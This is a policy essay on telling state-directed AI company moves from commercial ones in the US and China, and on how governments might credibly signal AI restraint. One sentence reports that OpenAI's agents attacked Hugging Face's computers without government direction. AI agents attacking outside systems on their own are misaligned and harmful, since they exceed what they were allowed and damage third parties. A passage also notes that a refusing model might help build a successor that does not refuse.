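The United States has moved closer to its companies, partly because of China, and other countries have noticed. There is much less evidence that their suspicion is now pushing American companies further towards the state. That could happen if companies lost foreign customers and came to depend on federal contracts, but in 2026 the leading AI companies had plenty of private demand.

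China has not moved steadily toward looser or tighter state control either. In April 2025 it passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, which The Wire China describes as a sign of looser control. But the promise only partly committed Beijing to restraint. A year later Beijing ordered the Manus sale undone, which shows how far it still reserved the right to intervene.

### The case for treating them differently

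A Chinese executive who wants to refuse an official request has little recourse. Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer, received an 18-year prison sentence for corruption after criticising the handling of Covid-19 and calling Xi a clown. Officials stopped Ant Group's listing days before it was due, after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators. Anthropic, by contrast, refused the Pentagon in public and won an injunction within a month.

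Cases like Ren's and Ma's also affect companies that never receive an order. The head of the search engine Sogou said that companies in step with the state could expect massive support, and that those wanting to go their own way would probably find things painful. If executives guess what officials want and do it unasked, anyone who counts only direct orders will underestimate Beijing's influence. American executives may do this too, but they risk much less if they guess wrong.

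China's weaker press also changes what an observer should infer when no report of state direction appears. Suppose there is a 30% chance that officials directed a launch, and that reporters would uncover this half the time in the United States but only one time in ten in China. If no report appears, the estimate should fall to 18% for the American company but only to 28% for the Chinese one. An observer could therefore treat the two companies differently without prejudice.

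These are good reasons to start with a higher estimate of state control for a Chinese company and to be cautious about using its products. A 2020 report on Huawei from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs found little reason to believe that the company wanted to serve political purposes, but concluded that its surroundings made full independence impossible. Several governments used similar reasoning to exclude Huawei from their 5G networks. They did not need to show that Beijing had ever given Huawei an order, because a network operator also has to worry about future orders.

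### Why the power to compel does not prove direction

Judging what Beijing wants is a different task, because a government that can direct a company may rarely do so. In the probability model used earlier, *k* is the chance that the government actually decides what the company does, which depends on how often it could decide and how often it uses that power. Suppose Beijing could make 90% of launch decisions and Washington 30%, and that companies left alone launch 80% of the time. An observer starts with a 50% belief that the government is competitive, and the table shows that belief after one launch.

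| How often the government uses its power | Chinese launch | American launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every time it can | 92% | 61% |
| One time in ten | 53% | 51% |

The threefold difference in power matters a great deal if both governments always use their power, but hardly matters if they seldom do. The true figures are unknown and may differ between the two countries. If Chinese companies often anticipate official wishes, the Chinese figure should be above 53%. But citing the National Intelligence Law is not enough to justify 92%, and OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" on roughly that basis.

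Chinese companies also behave in ways that are hard to explain if officials decide everything. Manus's founders moved to Singapore and sold to an American buyer, and large technology companies kept ordering Nvidia chips while officials were promoting domestic ones.

American courts protect only companies that are willing to sue. *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise*, a Project Syndicate commentary published in a fuller version by *The Bhutanese*, notes that nobody had yet gone to court to challenge the administration's early deals with companies, and that corporate America had stayed silent. So even though American companies can sue, their silence may mean that they agree with the government, that they are afraid, or that the government asked them for nothing.

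### The stricter test in international law

The "effective control" test in international law draws a sharper line than politicians do between being able to direct an act and actually directing it. Applying the test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But the court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because nobody had shown that Washington directed or enforced those particular acts. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, owning a company also does not by itself make the company's conduct an act of the state. By this standard, neither a law requiring cooperation nor a 10% shareholding would make a model launch a government act.

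The legal test for state responsibility is strict because a state found responsible must make reparation, and the injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. A foreign ministry judging a rival's intentions needs only a probability, which it can revise later. It may also care about launches that break no international rule and so raise no question of legal responsibility.

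Governments sometimes act on the looser political judgement as if it met the legal standard, for example when they describe a company's product launch as an attack by its state. If the company acted alone, the accused government gave no order that it could admit to or withdraw. It will probably see the accusation as hostile, and may form closer ties with its companies to prepare for further accusations.

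## Signs that a move is state-directed or commercial

A government can avoid such mistaken accusations by checking the evidence on each move first. Outsiders can look for eight signs:

- whether the move cost the company money
- who paid for it
- whether the company's competitors at home made the same move together
- whether official documents preceded it
- whether officials knew beforehand
- whether the company could have refused
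- whether state media had coverage ready or came to the story late
- whether the company carried on after government policy changed

### Methods for judging direction and intent

In *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), William Norris examines when Beijing can make companies serve its foreign policy. A review published by LSE (2016) lists five conditions: how far the state and the company share goals, how the market is structured, how united the state is, how the company reports to it, and which side has more resources. Norris considers market structure and state unity the most important, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

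These conditions help show whether officials could have controlled a company, but not whether they did. The Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* describes the Communist Party's command over Chinese companies as "not ironclad" and adds that the companies form many foreign ties without Beijing's foreign policy in mind.

Economists who study industrial policy have a similar problem, because governments use the same subsidies and tariffs for many purposes. *Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Perez, 2025) classifies policies by their goals and finds that industrial policy mostly supports sectors in which a country is already strong. Policies that use the same instruments for other purposes show no such pattern. A subsidy or a state shareholding is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of what a government wants.

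In their codebook, Juhász and colleagues tell readers to look for a policy's stated reason, not to treat its effects as intentions, and to answer "not enough information" when the text gives no reason. The rule about effects is hard to follow, and one of the codebook's own examples breaks it by classifying a French law on book prices as industrial policy because it disadvantaged foreign companies in practice. Readers must also take stated goals at face value, which is reasonable for a large database but unsafe for judging a rival's intentions.

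Intelligence analysts have a method that allows for deception. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) recommends a grid with every plausible explanation across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and discards evidence that fits them all equally well. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two items that might be false. Heuer also suggests rating how easily someone could fake each item.

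The method has a mixed record. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained ones whose answers the researchers could score. Only three trained analysts took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 untrained ones.

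An analyst judging an AI launch could make the same mistake by forgetting how many launches are ordinary business. The grid is good for finding the evidence that matters, but the analyst should also estimate how common state direction is before looking at the case.

### Following the money

Companies usually avoid losses they don't expect to recover, so a move that clearly cost a company money suggests outside pressure. China's restrictions on the H200, for example, kept companies from buying chips they wanted. But an apparent loss can also be an investment, as when DeepSeek gave R1 away and gained users around the world. A company can also fake a sacrifice by holding back a model that wasn't ready, and a government can hide its pressure by compensating the company through an unrelated contract.

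The source of funding is another sign, because a government that wants something built usually has to pay for it. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was DeepSeek's only funder until June 2026, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). State investors then supplied 2% of that month's funding round and about 27% of October's, according to figures from The Information cited in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

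The state has less influence than the 27% suggests. The October investors together own about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state's part of that stake is just under 5% of the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that these investors also have no votes. In June, only the national AI fund invested outside this non-voting structure, and it put in about 980 million yuan, roughly 0.25% of the company's value at the time.

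Investors can have influence beyond their votes. Two of the new investors, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, could become important customers. A state could also hide its funding by passing it through private investors, but money that arrives after a launch cannot have paid for that launch.

### Timing

If several competitors make the same unusual move together, they are probably responding to a common cause, but that cause may be the market rather than the state. Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance of publishing a model's weights in a given month. All five would do so by chance about once in 3,000 months. But if a foreign competitor's success raises each company's chance to 80%, all five will do so in about a third of such months, with no official involved. Moves made at different times don't rule out state direction, because officials who want to conceal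 an instruction can tell companies to stagger them.

An official document is better evidence of direction if it asks for something specific and appears before the company has committed itself. The White House's AI Action Plan does not meet the second condition, because OpenAI had already promised an open model. General plans are much weaker evidence. *Decoding China's industrial policies* (2025) lists keyword searches of five-year plans among researchers' methods for measuring industrial policy. Such searches can show which sectors Beijing favours, but they would miss secret instructions, and almost any Chinese AI launch will match some plan. A government can therefore publish a broad plan shortly before a launch it expects and take the credit.

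Officials who knew about a move in advance had a chance to stop it, which makes their inaction more informative. But they often know for routine reasons, since Chinese companies need approval for public chatbots and Washington has asked American companies to submit models for testing before release. Officials can also lie, either by pretending to be surprised or by claiming to have planned something they had only just learned about. The conflicting accounts of how Jensen Huang came to be on Air Force One show how hard such claims are to check, even when journalists have sources on both sides.

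### Refusal, publicity and persistence

The best evidence that a company could have refused is that another company refused and suffered nothing. Anthropic published no open-weight model, yet in 2025 the Pentagon offered it as much as it offered OpenAI. If no company has refused, they may all agree with the government or all be afraid of it. A company and a government could stage a small disagreement to make the company look independent, but they would be much less likely to stage one as expensive as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

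State media can have interviews and long features ready on launch day only if someone told them in advance, though that person may have worked for the company, since businesses routinely brief journalists before a launch. Late coverage suggests that officials noticed a success and decided to use it, but it is also the easiest sign to fake, because a government that controls newspapers can tell them to wait. Coverage prepared for launch day should therefore count for more than late coverage.

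A company acting on state orders should change course when the orders change, while one acting for itself should carry on if it still can. Anthropic called for tighter chip controls in March 2025 and was still doing so in May 2026, after Trump had licensed exports of the H200 chip, which is strong evidence that the position was its own. A company that stops selling something after a ban has shown only that it obeys the law. This sign is hard to fake because a company would have to keep up the pretence for months or years, but it also takes that long to observe, so it can't help with judging a new launch.

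### The signs applied to four cases

"Unknown" in the table means the evidence discussed so far does not settle the point. State media coverage does not apply to the American cases because the US government has no equivalent of China's party-controlled press.

| Sign | R1 | gpt-oss | H20 and H200 sales | Anthropic's May 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cost the company money? | Probably little | Probably little, as the best models stayed closed | No, though Washington took a share | Unknown |
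| Who paid? | High-Flyer | OpenAI, with no known subsidy | Chinese customers | Anthropic |
| Did competitors move together? | Unknown | No, Meta became more closed | AMD accepted the same 15% terms | No, Nvidia lobbied for looser controls |
| Did official documents come first? | Only general plans | Before the release but after the promise | Yes | Mainly on distillation |
| Did officials know beforehand? | Unknown | Yes, OpenAI had announced it | Yes, they issued the licences | Unknown |
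| Could the company refuse? | Unknown | Yes | Yes, it could decline to sell | Very probably |
| Was state media coverage ready? | Unknown | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Did it continue after policy changed? | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | No, the April 2025 licence rule stopped H20 sales | Yes |
| Best description | Commercial, later adopted | Commercial, with wording that suited officials | Commercial, with state permission | Lobbying, partly adopted later |

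R1 has the most unknowns, but these reflect Chinese secrecy and should not count as evidence of state direction. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, as the chip sales show. Officials knew about the sales, documents came first, and the H20 trade stopped when policy changed, but all of this would be true of any product that needs an export licence. Nvidia had wanted to sell these chips all along, and the government decided whether it could.

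### R1, one piece of evidence at a time

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30% chance that Chinese officials directed R1's launch. The likelihoods here are rough judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

The analyst first estimates that if officials wanted to send a message, the chance of a release on a day as politically significant as Trump's inauguration might be one in two, compared with the earlier estimate of one in six if DeepSeek chose the date for its own reasons. That raises the probability that the state directed the release to 56%. Liang also met Premier Li Qiang that day. The meeting would have taken place anyway, but officials might be somewhat more likely to invite the head of a company whose launch they had arranged. If state direction made the invitation one and a half times as likely, the probability rises to 66%.

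The analyst then learns that state media promoted R1 as proof that sanctions had failed. Beijing would have celebrated a Chinese success whoever had planned it, so the estimate should stay at 66%, even though the coverage seems to confirm state direction. An analyst who stopped here would report that officials probably directed the launch, and could support the claim with true facts.

If private funding is a third as likely with state direction as without it, the probability of direction falls to 39%, making it less likely than not. The analyst then assumes that the chip shortage Goodrich suspected after the launch is half as likely under direction, which lowers the probability to 24%. The state broadcaster's account of Li's remarks that day did not mention R1. If that omission is also half as likely under direction, the probability falls to 14%.

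Heuer's check on crucial evidence shows how much the estimate depends on the evidence about funding. Without that evidence, the probability of state direction would be 33%, so the discovery of secret state money would matter a great deal. The last two items may be one piece of evidence, since both reflect a lack of official preparation, and counting only one of them gives 24%. An analyst who started at 60% instead of 30% would end at 36%. R1 was probably a commercial launch under all these estimates, but none comes close to ruling out state direction.

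An analyst should also consider whether Beijing directed the launch and hid its role, but the evidence leaves this no more likely than it was at the start. The private money and Li's silence would not count against hidden direction, because they could be part of the disguise. The launch's coincidence with the inauguration and Liang's publicised meeting with the premier first made direction look likely, but they do not support hidden direction, because a government hiding its role would have had good reason to avoid both.

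### Commercial moves that the state later adopts

R1 is hard to label because the Chinese state embraced it after its launch. Calling it "state-directed" wrongly treats the launch as evidence of what Beijing wanted in January 2025, but an observer who calls it "commercial" may overlook how much Beijing has since invested in DeepSeek's success. American policy on distillation developed similarly, with companies making the accusation first and the White House taking it up later.

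International lawyers have a way to handle such changes. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders later decided to keep it occupied. The International Court of Justice treated the initial seizure separately from that decision, which turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state can also adopt only part of someone's conduct.

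Chinese state media praised R1, but endorsement alone did not amount to the state adopting openness. Beijing came closer when it exempted open-source releases in its draft export controls, because it was using its own powers to protect what companies were doing. But the draft would also require licenses for some future releases, so Beijing was adopting openness only in part.

The legal approach would mislead an intelligence analyst about a state's original intentions when the state adopts conduct after the fact. If a state clearly adopts conduct as its own, courts can hold it responsible for that conduct from the beginning. Under the commentary, this can apply even if the state had tried to prevent the conduct and deeply regretted it. That makes sense when somebody has to pay for the damage, but a government's later approval does not show that it wanted the act when it happened.

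Officials may also describe a company's move as national strategy once it has succeeded. In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman called American talk of a race with China more of a "rationalization of policy" after the fact than the main reason for it. If so, talk of a race after a launch is weak evidence of why the launch happened.

A move's relationship to the state can change, so it is more useful to record who started the move, when the state took it up, and what the state has done with it since than to give it a single label. Healey's spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks has several degrees, which makes it better than a choice between "state-directed" and "commercial", but a single position on it still cannot describe a change over time. DeepSeek started R1, the state took it up in the weeks after the launch, and state publicity, supervision and investment have gradually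 increased since. A foreign government can then treat the launch as evidence about DeepSeek and the later decisions as evidence about Beijing.

### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders can check some of this from public information, such as release dates, official plans, published weights and chip prices. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company registration records revealed the investors in DeepSeek's second funding round, although DeepSeek had not released details. Nvidia told shareholders about its export licences, and Anthropic's lawsuit made public some of its correspondence with the Pentagon.

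The evidence on prior knowledge and freedom to refuse is mostly private. Companies hold launch schedules, messages from officials and any side agreements with investors. Governments hold their instructions to companies and the regulators' files, and a rival's intelligence service may have obtained some of this material. It can be decisive, but whoever has it chooses what to release. The anonymous American official who accused DeepSeek of helping China's military may have had good evidence, but outsiders could not apply Heuer's test of how easily someone could have faked it.

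More evidence about DeepSeek may become public soon. 郑 reports that the company has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new state-backed investors, to prepare a share listing in Shanghai. A prospectus would normally disclose government subsidies and major shareholders. The listing would also need official approval, which would give Beijing a new way to pressure the company just as outsiders got their best view of its finances.

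## Whether a government can send a credible signal about AI

Rivals will probably never see most of the private evidence about a company's decisions, so a government that wants to show restraint credibly has to do something visible that a less restrained government would avoid. Some people would say this is impossible when companies build the models, because companies can act against any official promise or develop AI faster than it anticipated. A more hopeful view is that a government can visibly constrain its companies through licences, inspections, limits on computing power and penalties. A more modest view is that a government should make promises only about what it controls itself, such as military use, procurement, chip exports and incident reporting.

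### Promises that companies can break

Suppose a government sincerely promises that none of its six leading AI companies will cross some limit. If each company has a 90% chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all six comply is only 53%. If the government's rules raise each company's chance to 99%, the chance that all six comply rises to 94%.

Rules also make a broken promise more damaging, because the government can no longer blame its companies. Suppose a rival starts with even odds that the promise is sincere, and that an insincere government would always let at least one of its six companies cross the limit. If each company independently had a 90% chance of complying under a sincere government, the rival should put the chance of insincerity at 68% after a breach. If rules raised each company's chance of complying to 99%, the rival should put it at 94%.

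Neither government promised in 2026 to hold its companies to a limit, so there was no test of whether companies would exceed a promised limit. In September the American companies instead asked for more restraint than their government wanted.

A company can also publicly disagree with its government and still obey it. On 12 June the Trump administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company objected publicly but took both models offline the same day. A rival should therefore pay more attention to whether companies comply than to whether they agree.

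### The restraint paper

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten that rival's survival. They call such a threat "trampling". Restraint, as they define it, would let the United States keep building AI and keep its lead. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, since a war started by a frightened rival would do great damage even if America won.

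The paper divides commitments into costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible. To provide such a guarantee, the United States might build only AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling, or AI that refuses to use them. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that did refuse might still help build a successor that didn't. Locking the refusal into every later generation could also prevent developers from correcting a model's faults.

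Costly signals face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger.

Their formal model shows how large a penalty would have to be. The United States first accepts a penalty *P* that it will suffer if it later tramples its rival. The rival sees this and either waits or attacks at once, in which case each side loses *W*. An aggressive American government would gain *D* from trampling the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If *P* is at least as large as *D*, there is a stable outcome in which both kinds of government accept the penalty, the rival waits, and neither kind tramples it. The rival can wait without knowing which kind of government it faces because the penalty deters even an aggressive one.

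It is harder to make the penalty reveal which kind of government the rival faces, because an aggressive government would have to refuse the penalty even though refusing meant immediate war. In the model, this requires *P* to be at least *D* + *W*, and the government must fear leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it fears war. If *D* is 100 and *W* is 20, a penalty of 100 is enough to reassure the rival, but it must be at least 120 to reveal intentions.

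The table lists the main measures in the paper. The last column is based on who controls each item today.

| Measure | What it involves | Main difficulty | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Officials keep repeating and updating their assurances | Mostly cheap talk | Government |
| Model specifications | Documents that define a model's intended behaviour require respect for other countries' sovereignty | Models do not always follow them | AI companies |
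| Hardware limits | Chips keep AI from having certain abilities | The technology may take several years | Chipmakers and AI companies |
| Oversight of secret weapons | More of Congress learns about weapons derived from AI | The change may suggest that such weapons are coming | Pentagon and Congress |
| War powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike | Some attacks may escape the legal definition | Congress and the president |
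| Escrow | America keeps AI chips in a country that could seize them | America might take them back by force | Government and the chips' owners |
| Active shields | Weapons work only after an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the sensors | Pentagon |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike disables key American assets | A rival might fake the trigger | Government and the assets' owners |

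Patell and Guest consider the last three speculative and very unlikely to win American support today. The others have gaps. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

They think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be. Credibility is hardest to establish if the rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage. If the rival has more realistic doubts, partial reassurance can work. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would get it, and a 40% chance that America would then trample others. The overall danger is 6%. Measures that halve the last figure would reduce the overall danger to 3%, which could be enough to prevent an attack.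 If the rival were certain of the first two points, the same measures would still leave a danger of 20%.

### How the paper treats private developers

Patell and Guest acknowledge that most of their measures are aimed at the government, even though companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They reply that the government could buy dangerous capabilities from companies that remain independent, that the government and companies might become more closely connected, and that rivals may think they are already close.

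The first reply is persuasive for the danger the paper addresses. Trampling another country would presumably take a military or an intelligence agency, so a credible limit on those agencies would help no matter who built the model. The limit would not cover a company whose agents attack foreign computers without anyone in government wanting it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

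The reply is less convincing for measures that change the models themselves, because these depend on the government first binding its companies. Washington can ask a company to write respect for sovereignty into its model specification, but it would need a law or a contract to require this.

### Why binding companies can look like mobilisation

A government that restricts its AI companies angers powerful businesses and may slow its own economy. Patell and Guest's reasoning suggests that accepting these consequences is by itself weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since an aggressive government might also accept them to avoid an early attack. For the signal to be credible, the restrictions have to make it harder for the government to do what other states fear.

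But a government that wanted to dominate others with AI would also want more control over the companies that build it. With a licensing system, officials could keep a powerful model off the market while the armed forces used it. Inspectors inside a company could report on its safety and on which of its discoveries would be useful in a war. A foreign observer could reasonably see either measure as preparation for a race.

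A binding limit on AI firms is better evidence of a government's restraint if it also applies to the government's own use, if outsiders can check it, and if officials cannot quietly lift it. A cap on the computing power used for any training run, including military ones, would meet the first condition. A rule that lets officials approve or reject each model as they see fit would meet none of the three.

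### How far Washington binds its companies

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June explicitly rules out turning its voluntary testing programme into compulsory licensing. Officials use a classified test linked to hacking ability to decide which models are covered, and the threshold is secret.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House would not disclose what its finished framework for testing AI models contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies the next day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that officials had still not published it.

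Washington was much more forceful outside this programme. Its directive to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). When OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the end of June, officials had to approve the trusted partners one by one, 高 reports. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told 高 that this amounted to "soft compliance", in which companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

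So Washington can stop or delay some closed models. But secret criteria are a poor way to signal restraint, because a rival cannot tell whether officials are applying a rule or deciding case by case. The framework also left out open-weight models. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) interpreted this as an implicit admission that Chinese open models had become too important to ignore, and as a chance for American companies to exploit them. Washington had not publicly explained the exemption, so Chinese commentators could easily offer their own explanations.

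On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but no company was required to follow it. The signatories are supposed to police themselves through four levels of checks, some of which involve outside evaluators and independent board members. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

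The accord became more specific in December, when the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon, which released its open model Ergo in December, has not signed.

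The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on these dates. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic hostile in March. Choosing these leaders may be sensible for a government worried about hacking, but it makes the oversight look more like part of the national security apparatus.

Congress could give the government much firmer powers. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

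| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can officials stop a model? | Can officials limit the pace of progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June testing framework | Voluntary | Not formally | No |
| Export-control directive | Used on Anthropic in June | Yes, by barring foreign users | No |
| September accord | Voluntary | No | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | No |
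| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, every advanced model would need approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, and evaluators would work inside companies | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That would still matter to a foreign government, because a statute is public and harder for the next president to discard, and companies could challenge its misuse in court. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

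The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a binding limit that a rival might value, because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. The draft's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI keeps advancing at its 2026 pace, limits that start so late may do little to reassure a rival.

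### How far Beijing binds its companies

Chinese companies already need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The main rules, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, don't cover development that involves no service to the public in mainland China. Officials can use them to block a chatbot, but not to limit how powerful a model a company trains in private. The rules are good evidence that Beijing wants to control what its citizens read, but we can infer little from them about whether it intends to race to build more powerful AI.

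The export controls that Beijing proposed in October would go further by requiring a licence for some future open releases. Beijing has also used powers that have little to do with AI rules, as when it reversed the sale of Manus and discouraged companies from buying American chips. In these interventions, Beijing showed more control over companies than Washington did in most of its disputes.

Beijing has difficulty making commitments that it can't easily reverse. The Manus order came only a year after a law that promised private companies stronger rights. A government that can limit its companies overnight can usually lift the limit just as quickly, so a rival would have to keep checking that the limit still applied.

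Informal orders also make weaker signals because a government may not explain them publicly. Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 are some of the best evidence that it is not prioritizing a race to frontier AI. But foreigners learned of them mainly from press reports, and Beijing never presented them as restraint.

### Promises about what the government controls

Military use seems the best subject for a narrower promise, because the government gives the orders. Patell and Guest suggest changing the rules for special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons projects. The defence secretary can currently waive normal reporting on such a programme and inform only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Washington could forbid such waivers for weapons derived from AI. It could also adopt a policy against AI-enabled first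 strikes and tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president keep most of Congress uninformed for long periods.

A foreign government could read a new law of this kind but could not see inside the programmes. It would be reassured by knowing that more Americans with different interests were watching them. That is far from proof, but it is stronger evidence than a private assurance from the president.

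Procurement offers weaker signals. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits on military use, a rival would have learned that officials were willing to sign a contract containing them. But the contract would have been hard to enforce, since Anthropic could not monitor how the Pentagon used Claude. Rivals could learn more from the refusal, because the Pentagon gave something up by refusing.

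Washington also controls chip licences, but its officials have used them for conflicting purposes. The incident channel proposed in September is a more credible signal because it serves both countries. In October, the White House task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If companies comply, the government will have more information to pass on to Beijing.

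These promises are believable partly because they are narrow. They leave a rival uncertain about how capable American models will become, and a government that fears falling permanently behind will care more about that than about hotlines. But they do not depend on six or more companies behaving well, and a rival can test some of them long before AI could give anyone dominance.

### When companies' pledges help

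CSET argues that a company's pledge can make official policy more credible when the two match, but this holds only if the company was free to withhold the pledge. The six companies that signed the same text at the White House on the same day sent little more than one message. After Washington's treatment of Anthropic, some of them may also have thought it unwise to refuse.

Binding companies and winning their agreement can both make a government's signal more credible, but the two partly conflict. The more firmly a government binds its companies, the less their agreement adds to its credibility. A government with weak control gains more from a sincere company pledge but is less able to enforce it.

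When a pledge goes beyond official policy, the problem is instead that rivals may not trust it. Chinese commentators read Amodei's September proposal as marketing, or as a way to preserve America's lead. A rival could also lose time by slowing down in response to a promise that no government will enforce. Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to pause training at certain danger thresholds.

A company's pledge is more useful if outsiders can check it, as they could with Amodei's promise to admit independent evaluators. The accord that followed also called for outside evaluation. A foreign government could learn more from the evaluators' findings than from the signatures on the accord, if the companies let the evaluators publish.

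### Whether open disagreement helps

Schultz's research on crises found that an opposition party's support can make a government's threat more credible. A promise of restraint needs a different test, because the people most likely to attack it are those who want to race ahead on AI. If they are angry, they probably expect the government to keep its promise. A rival should be more doubtful if people who want restraint call the promise empty.

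The September accord was a weak signal by this test. Basu reports that David Sacks, who opposes heavy regulation, treated it as having achieved its goal, while Amodei called it only "a start".

Disagreement also helps outsiders check what a government is doing. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria for assessing models and questioned the basis for its action against Anthropic. In December, members of both parties pressed Jensen Huang about chip diversion. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so an administration that secretly broke a promise would face opponents with the power to demand documents.

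The same opponents make promises less durable, since they may reverse a policy if they win office. Broad support would reduce this risk but is scarce. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July. He has not formally joined the revised version.

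Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it, though they also cite a survey experiment by Takei that found such punishment could make assurances credible. Voters may also want limits on AI for their own reasons. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. If that view lasts, a president who abandoned an agreed limit would be breaking a promise to Americans as well as to Beijing.

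China's leaders have no legal opposition that could expose or punish a broken promise in this way. They can still make sacrifices, such as turning away American chips. But foreign governments could not count on Chinese politicians to reveal that a Chinese limit on AI had lapsed, so they would need to verify any such limit more directly.
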